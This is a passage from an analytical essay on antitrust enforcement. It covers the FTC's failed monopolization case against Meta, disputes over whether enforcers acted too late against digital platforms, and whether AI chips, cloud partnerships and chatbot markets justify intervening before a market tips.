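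The law may be part of the answer. The government can block the purchase of a company that is not yet a serious rival only if it persuades a court that the company would probably have become one. Jon Nuechterlein, a former FTC general counsel who led the conversation with Kovacic, called the law on such cases "notoriously pro-defendant". The FTC lost one in 2023, when it tried to stop Meta from buying Within, a maker of virtual-reality apps. So although the facts of 2012 would have supported a challenge to the Instagram deal, a court might still have rejected it.

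The FTC sued in December 2020, and a judge dismissed its first complaint the following summer. In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, an official who helped rewrite the complaint recalls that the team knew the case was late. They thought that even if the FTC won, a remedy might not arrive until 2029, 17 years after the Instagram deal.

The FTC lost its monopolization case against Meta on 18 November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled after a six-week trial that the agency had failed to prove the market it had alleged. The FTC had claimed that Meta monopolized "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. According to the law firm WSGR, Boasberg found that both competed with Meta, and that Meta had no monopoly once they were counted.

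The ruling depended on timing as much as on the choice of market. The FTC sued under a provision that lets it go to court only when a company "is violating" the law or is about to. Boasberg read this as requiring the FTC to prove a monopoly at the time of trial, so a monopoly in 2012, or even in 2020, would not have been enough. He therefore did not decide whether the purchases were unlawful when Facebook made them.

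Kovacic thinks the FTC could have avoided this limit by using its own internal tribunal, where the limit doesn't apply and the agency could have argued that the effects of an earlier monopoly persisted. The Justice Department doesn't face the limit either. Kovacic suspects the FTC chose federal court so that New York and other states could join the case, but their claims failed separately and the FTC was still bound by the limit. The FTC lost partly because it was late, and its choice of court made the delay more damaging.

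People who favor restraint see the outcome as evidence that the market stayed open to competitors. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, cites TikTok's growth as a sign of how vulnerable dominant positions can be. Digital products are often free, switching is easy and people can use several at once, so market shares can shift abruptly. In the invented example of the two messaging services, the smaller one survives under these conditions.

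Supporters of the suit draw the opposite lesson. *Antitrust delayed is antitrust denied*, the Oman Observer's reprint of a 2025 commentary, argues that TikTok's success is weak evidence about Facebook's power in 2012. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, spent so heavily to attract users that it was at one point among the largest advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, which few newcomers could afford. The Open Markets Institute's *U.S. Court Fails to Apply Antitrust Law in Meta Case* blames the FTC for approving the deals in the first place.

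Each side is partly right, because TikTok did not really beat Facebook at connecting friends. It shows people videos by strangers, so new users don't need friends on the app, and the network effect that protected Facebook mattered much less. Meta then also shifted toward showing posts from people users don't know. In its appeal brief, Meta says that friends' posts are under 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Facebook may have remained dominant in helping people keep up with friends while that activity shrank. This weakens the view that a tipped market gives its winner lasting power, but it doesn't show that people lost nothing in the years when Instagram might have been a competitor.

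The FTC gave notice of its appeal on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026), and was still pressing it in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Law360 reported in May that the agency argues Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued. If the FTC wins that point, the test would move back to 2020, still eight years after the Instagram deal.

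### The hindsight objection

Others have stated explicitly the lesson that Kanter mostly implied. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2024) wrote that agencies carry "collective guilt" for doing too little about digital monopolies and "missed all signs in the past". The AI Now Institute quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, as saying in January 2024 that inaction "was a policy choice". The former official in the Financial Times warned that Washington was repeating the mistake by supporting the big cloud companies' deals with AI developers.

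Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Bill Baer ran the Antitrust Division from 2013 to 2016, when neither the Division nor the FTC brought a monopolization case against Google or Facebook. After the search remedy, Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, went further than Kanter by calling for an overhaul of policy to make it forward-looking on competition in AI.

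All of them are open to the objection that they rely on hindsight. Instagram stands out among the many small companies that large ones bought because of its later success, which came under Facebook's ownership and with Facebook's money and engineers. Alone, it might have grown into a rival, stayed small or sold itself to another large company. The commentary in the Oman Observer concedes that such questions are "inherently counterfactual", but says it is easier to predict the future than to reconstruct a present that never happened. That claim is doubtful. A better argument is that merger law requires the government to show only a deal's likely effects, so it has less to prove before a purchase than it does years later.

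A fair account of past enforcement would also include warnings that proved false. ICLE, a research center generally skeptical of tougher antitrust enforcement, cites Bayer's purchase of the seed company Monsanto. Critics expected the deal to raise seed prices, but prices have stayed roughly constant. ICLE admits that nobody knows what prices would have been without the deal, so its example has the same weakness as the examples of missed enforcement it is meant to counter.

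In January 2026, Kovacic told the Technology Policy Institute that the popular story oversimplifies the old decisions by treating them almost as a moral failure, a lack of courage and foresight. European officials, who were often more inclined to intervene, didn't do so either. He wanted researchers to reconstruct why each agency decided as it did before anyone drew lessons. He also thought that people undervalue conduct remedies, whose benefits take years to appear, and that the speed of the Microsoft litigation showed courts could handle such cases faster.

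Europe's experience with Google is the closest test of whether acting sooner would have helped. The European Commission opened its investigation in 2010. By 2018, two years before the Justice Department sued, it had fined the company over its shopping results and its Android contracts. Yet Caffarra, who wants stronger enforcement, says the European cases "singularly failed to make a dent" in the dominant companies' behavior. The cases were slow, some had unclear aims, and several ended in weak commitments. Europe, too, acted only after Google dominated search, so its record can't refute Kanter's argument. But it suggests that suing a few years sooner would have achieved little in search without a better remedy.

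The hindsight objection is weaker against the FTC's decision to clear Facebook's purchase of Instagram, because the agency had Zuckerberg's emails about the deal at the time. An official could have concluded from those emails alone, without foreseeing TikTok or Instagram's later size, that a company already dominant in social networking was paying to remove a possible competitor.

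## Whether AI calls for early intervention

Kanter's third premise was that AI has the features that made earlier markets tip. At Stanford he named data, computing power, network effects and the power that some companies already hold in the digital economy. How far each applies depends on the part of the industry, and one part can be competitive while another is not. Nvidia and a few others design AI chips. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that computing power to train models, and many companies sell products built on those models.

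### Data and network effects

The Justice Department invited public comments for the Stanford workshop. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, submitted in response, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) quoted Kanter's concerns and called such fears "overblown". They were referring to fears about data-network effects, such as the loop between users' queries and better results in Google search.

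Their best evidence was the early competition between chatbots. Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, and Meta arguably had the largest collection of real chats in the world. Yet ChatGPT drew about 207 million visitors in April 2023, against fewer than 20 million for Google's Bard. They also cited research suggesting that additional data brings diminishing returns, so a newcomer needs enough data but doesn't need to have more than its rivals.

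This is a good answer to Kanter's worry that companies with large existing data sets would keep others out, but it is less convincing about data that a chatbot gathers in use. Manne and colleagues themselves cite a theoretical paper by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, which distinguishes what a company learns from all its users from what it learns about each one. Users find it harder to switch from a chatbot that has learned about their work and habits, even to a rival trained on just as much data. But that advantage goes to the company that has the users, which in 2023 was OpenAI, a newcomer.

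### Computing power and the cloud companies' stakes

Computing power is harder for the critics to dismiss. A developer must spend heavily on training before it sells anything, but each additional customer costs relatively little to serve, so companies with many customers have an advantage. Marar (2024) replies in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* that cloud computing lowers this barrier because developers can rent computing power they could not afford to build. Renting does lower the barrier, but it also makes developers dependent on the companies they rent from.

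The law professor Jonathan Barnett thinks this dependence is mostly healthy. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) accepts that entry is expensive. He cites an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot cost about $500 million in full, rather than the few million dollars reported earlier. He argues that few investors will risk such sums on a company that loses money, so developers need rich partners, and enforcers who obstruct these partnerships will leave AI to the few companies that can pay for it alone.

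Barnett's main argument against intervention is that the partnerships are not exclusive. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which at first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the companies reduced this to a right of first refusal, and in October they dropped that too. OpenAI has also bought computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and supplied its chatbot to Apple. Microsoft has invested in other developers, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett says that if Microsoft meant to gain exclusive control of OpenAI's technology, it clearly failed.

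That deals with the fear that a cloud company will shut others out, but cloud companies' ownership stakes in AI developers create a second problem. Alphabet and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, both supply it with computing, and both develop models of their own. A company that owns part of a rival has less reason to take customers from it, and as a supplier it can see how much computing the rival buys. Both concerns remain even if the rival uses several clouds. How serious they are depends on the size of the stake. Microsoft's $16 million investment in Mistral bought less than 1 percent of the company, as Manne and colleagues point out, and could hardly give Microsoft influence over it.

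Existing dominance may matter most in how AI products reach users. Susan Athey, who was Kanter's chief economist, said in 2025 that AI newcomers struggle to get their technology onto phones because "the incumbents will not allow" the products they want to make. According to SIEPR's *The next battleground in antitrust?*, she thought this made a new phone maker more likely than at any time in 15 years. Of the concerns about AI, this one most resembles what Microsoft did to Netscape.

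### The high-water mark, two years on

In spring 2024, Kanter said that competition in AI might have peaked if a few companies held the data. Competition among models has not declined since then. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later, it ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and another Google model third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

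Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. In a 2024 interview quoted by Manne and colleagues, Athey said that two or three sufficiently good open models might be enough to constrain the companies selling closed ones. That condition now looks nearly met, at least for customers who don't need the best model.

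Google's return to the top supports one of the critics' predictions. Manne and colleagues had argued that the strongest competition for OpenAI might come from the big platforms, and that holding them back would therefore be a mistake. But they had also cited Google's early failure as evidence that its data and resources gave it little advantage, and Google's recovery weakens that evidence.

Usage is also much more concentrated than the rankings suggest. Barnett gives ChatGPT about 75 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2025, Microsoft's Copilot 9.4, Perplexity 7.4 and Google's Gemini almost 6. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by summing the squares of the market shares, which here gives about 5,800. Under the merger guidelines that Kanter and Khan issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Barnett fairly reads the figures as proof that the old giants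 do not dominate, but they also show one company far ahead. Chatbots may not be a separate market, though, since people can use a search engine for many of the same tasks.

Fewer companies supply the chips and computing that AI models depend on than make the models themselves. Barnett names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as the main suppliers of cloud computing for AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Few other companies could match that spending, though it is not a sign of collusion, since the four compete with one another and have designed chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. If AI has a choke point, it is more likely to be in chips and computing, where Kanter was looking when he spoke to the Financial Times in June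 2024, than in models.

### The dispute over error costs

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, made the classic argument for worrying more about mistaken antitrust suits than missed ones. He reasoned that a monopolist's high prices attract competitors, who eventually wear down a monopoly that a court wrongly left alone. But if a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, the precedent stands, and other companies give up the practice too.

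Barnett offers phones as an example of a market correcting itself. Nokia's Symbian system had 37 percent of the world's phones in early 2009 and 8 percent four years later, after Google released the open-source Android. Nokia did fall fast, but a market can replace its leader without becoming much more open. Google already dominated search, and European officials later fined it over its Android contracts.

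Kanter answered the error-cost argument in a speech at Fordham University in September 2022. According to Next TV's *DOJ's Jonathan Kanter*, he said that "monopolies do not self-correct" and that in digital markets they sustain themselves. FindKnowDo's *Assistant Attorney General Warns of Monopolization Risk in Digital Markets* quotes him describing a "flywheel effect" through which network effects make anticompetitive conduct reinforce itself. High prices may still attract newcomers, but the newcomers cannot get the users they need. Kanter said the Division had "moved past the error-cost error" and should no longer deliberately sue too little for fear of suing too often.

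Kanter had said something similar that May in *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks at New York City Bar*, when he told lawyers that "we are living through the error costs of underenforcement". He also said of specific outcomes that "we cannot predict" them "and we should not try", meaning that enforcers should protect rivalry without guessing who would win. That works well enough in a market that already has a monopolist, but acting before a market tips requires someone to judge how likely it is to tip. Neither speech was about AI, and the claim that monopolies last does not help an official tell which young markets will produce one.

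### When acting early is worth it

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that unlawful conduct will close a market unless someone stops it. Let H be the added harm of waiting until it has closed, and F the harm of intervening by mistake. Waiting then has an expected cost of pH and acting early one of (1−p)F, so acting early is better if

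pH > (1−p)F

which is the same as p > F/(F+H).

Suppose both sides put p at 30 percent. Someone who shares Kanter's views would estimate a large H and a small F, because they think closed markets stay closed and early remedies are mild. A critic would estimate the reverse, because they think markets reopen by themselves and bad precedents spread.

| | H | F | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting | Act early if p is above |
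|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanter's side | 100 | 25 | 30 | 17.5 | 20% |
| Critics | 40 | 160 | 12 | 112 | 80% |

They reach opposite conclusions while agreeing about the risk, though in practice they also disagree about p. The arguments over data, computing and exclusive contracts are mostly about p, the argument over self-correction is about H, and the one over precedent is about F. Under the legal definition, p also excludes a market that one company wins, even completely, by having the better product.

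An enforcer can also study the market before deciding whether to act. Suppose a year's study would show for certain whether the market was closing, and a year's delay would cause a loss of 40 if it was. On the figures for Kanter's side, studying first has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40, or 12, which is less than the 17.5 from acting at once. If the delay caused a loss of 80 instead, the expected loss from studying first would be 24, and acting at once would be better. This comparison overstates the benefits of both options, since real studies are less conclusive and early action sometimes fails.

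The lead in AI models changes often, which suggests that waiting a year to intervene would do fairly little harm. The case for acting early is stronger for acquisitions, because once two companies have merged their staff and technology, a court will find it hard to separate them.

### Whether early remedies are less invasive

Kanter told the Financial Times that acting in real time can be less invasive, which amounts to claiming that F is small. Microsoft's decision to give up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board fits this claim well. It came in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, and didn't require a lawsuit or a breakup. The later loosening of OpenAI's cloud contract also came after regulators had taken an interest, although OpenAI had its own reasons to want more suppliers. Barnett treats these changes as evidence that intervention was unnecessary,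 but they may equally be evidence that scrutiny worked, and the timing alone can't show which is right.

Other early remedies would be severe. Barnett argues that banning cloud companies from investing in developers would force developers to raise the money for their own computing, and that some would never start.

Hagiu and Wright's model, which Manne and colleagues cite, provides another counterexample. In it, making companies share data helps consumers when one company is far ahead, because the laggard can compete again. When the companies are evenly matched, sharing hurts consumers, because each company has less reason to cut prices to win users. A data-sharing order like the one Judge Mehta imposed on Google might therefore be useful after a market tips toward one company and harmful before. This is only a model, but it shows that an early remedy can do more harm than a late one, even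 without breaking up a company. Kanter's claim holds for stopping a merger or changing a contract clause, but it is doubtful for rules that would reshape a young market.

### What the law permits before a market tips

At the Stigler Center, Kanter distinguished reasons to worry about concentrated power from conduct "that violates the law". Under that distinction, ChatGPT's share of chatbot use is a reason to worry but not in itself a violation. An enforcer has roughly three tools for acting against violations.

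Merger review is the strongest tool for early intervention, and it covers partial purchases of stock as well as takeovers. Athey thinks the 2023 merger guidelines improved it. SIEPR reports her saying that if Microsoft had tried to buy Netscape 30 years ago, the guidelines of the time did not address such a deal, and officials might have allowed it. The 2023 guidelines address purchases of companies whose products are closely related to the buyer's.

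A Section 2 case is harder to bring early. Using power in one market to get ahead in another is not unlawful by itself, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court required a dangerous probability of monopolizing the second market. The nascent-competitor rule from the Microsoft case is an easier route for the government. It could cover a search monopolist that shut out chatbots, but not a chatbot company that shut out other chatbots before it had a monopoly.

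The third tool is study, including the FTC's power to demand documents from companies it has not accused of anything. If none of these tools is enough, Congress has to act. Kanter accepted that platforms required legislation. At Fordham he backed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, but Congress did not pass it.

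### What the agencies did

In June 2024 the New York Times reported that the two agencies had divided the main AI inquiries. Kanter's Division took Nvidia, while the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI.

The FTC was also looking at a deal that resembled a merger without being one. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, a model developer, along with other staff, and paid a reported $620 million for a non-exclusive license to its model. Manne and colleagues argued that hiring people falls outside merger law. Khan worried that deals of this kind sidestep merger review. British, German and European Union authorities examined it too, but Barnett reports that none of the investigations led to enforcement. In his data through 2025, it is the only case of a large technology company taking over a model developer, so it is the closest AI has come to the Instagram deal. To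 treat it the same way, an agency would have needed evidence comparable to Zuckerberg's emails, showing that Microsoft wanted to eliminate a rival.

The Division's public work on AI was mostly preparatory. Every section of the Department of Justice's report on the Stanford workshop ends with questions for further study. Kanter went furthest in the search case, where the Division asked Judge Mehta in November 2024, a month before Kanter left, to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

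In January 2025, just before President Trump took office, the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, and that some investors had rights to be consulted and to see confidential information. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for others to get computing power and hire engineers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The study supports the concern about the cloud companies' stakes better than any of the speeches, though it describes what the contracts allow more than what the companies had done under them.

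Trump's appointees continued some of this and narrowed the rest. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI stakes and asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments. Barnett considers even the notice requirement excessive. Bloomberg reported the same month that the FTC was continuing a broad inquiry into Microsoft, including its AI business. In July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation. Slater made her call to protect AI newcomers in September.

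In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust exemption that would let rival developers agree to slow down for safety. Without one, such an agreement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, did not name Anthropic but said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both new regulation and an exemption. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he thought the combination would protect existing companies from new competitors.
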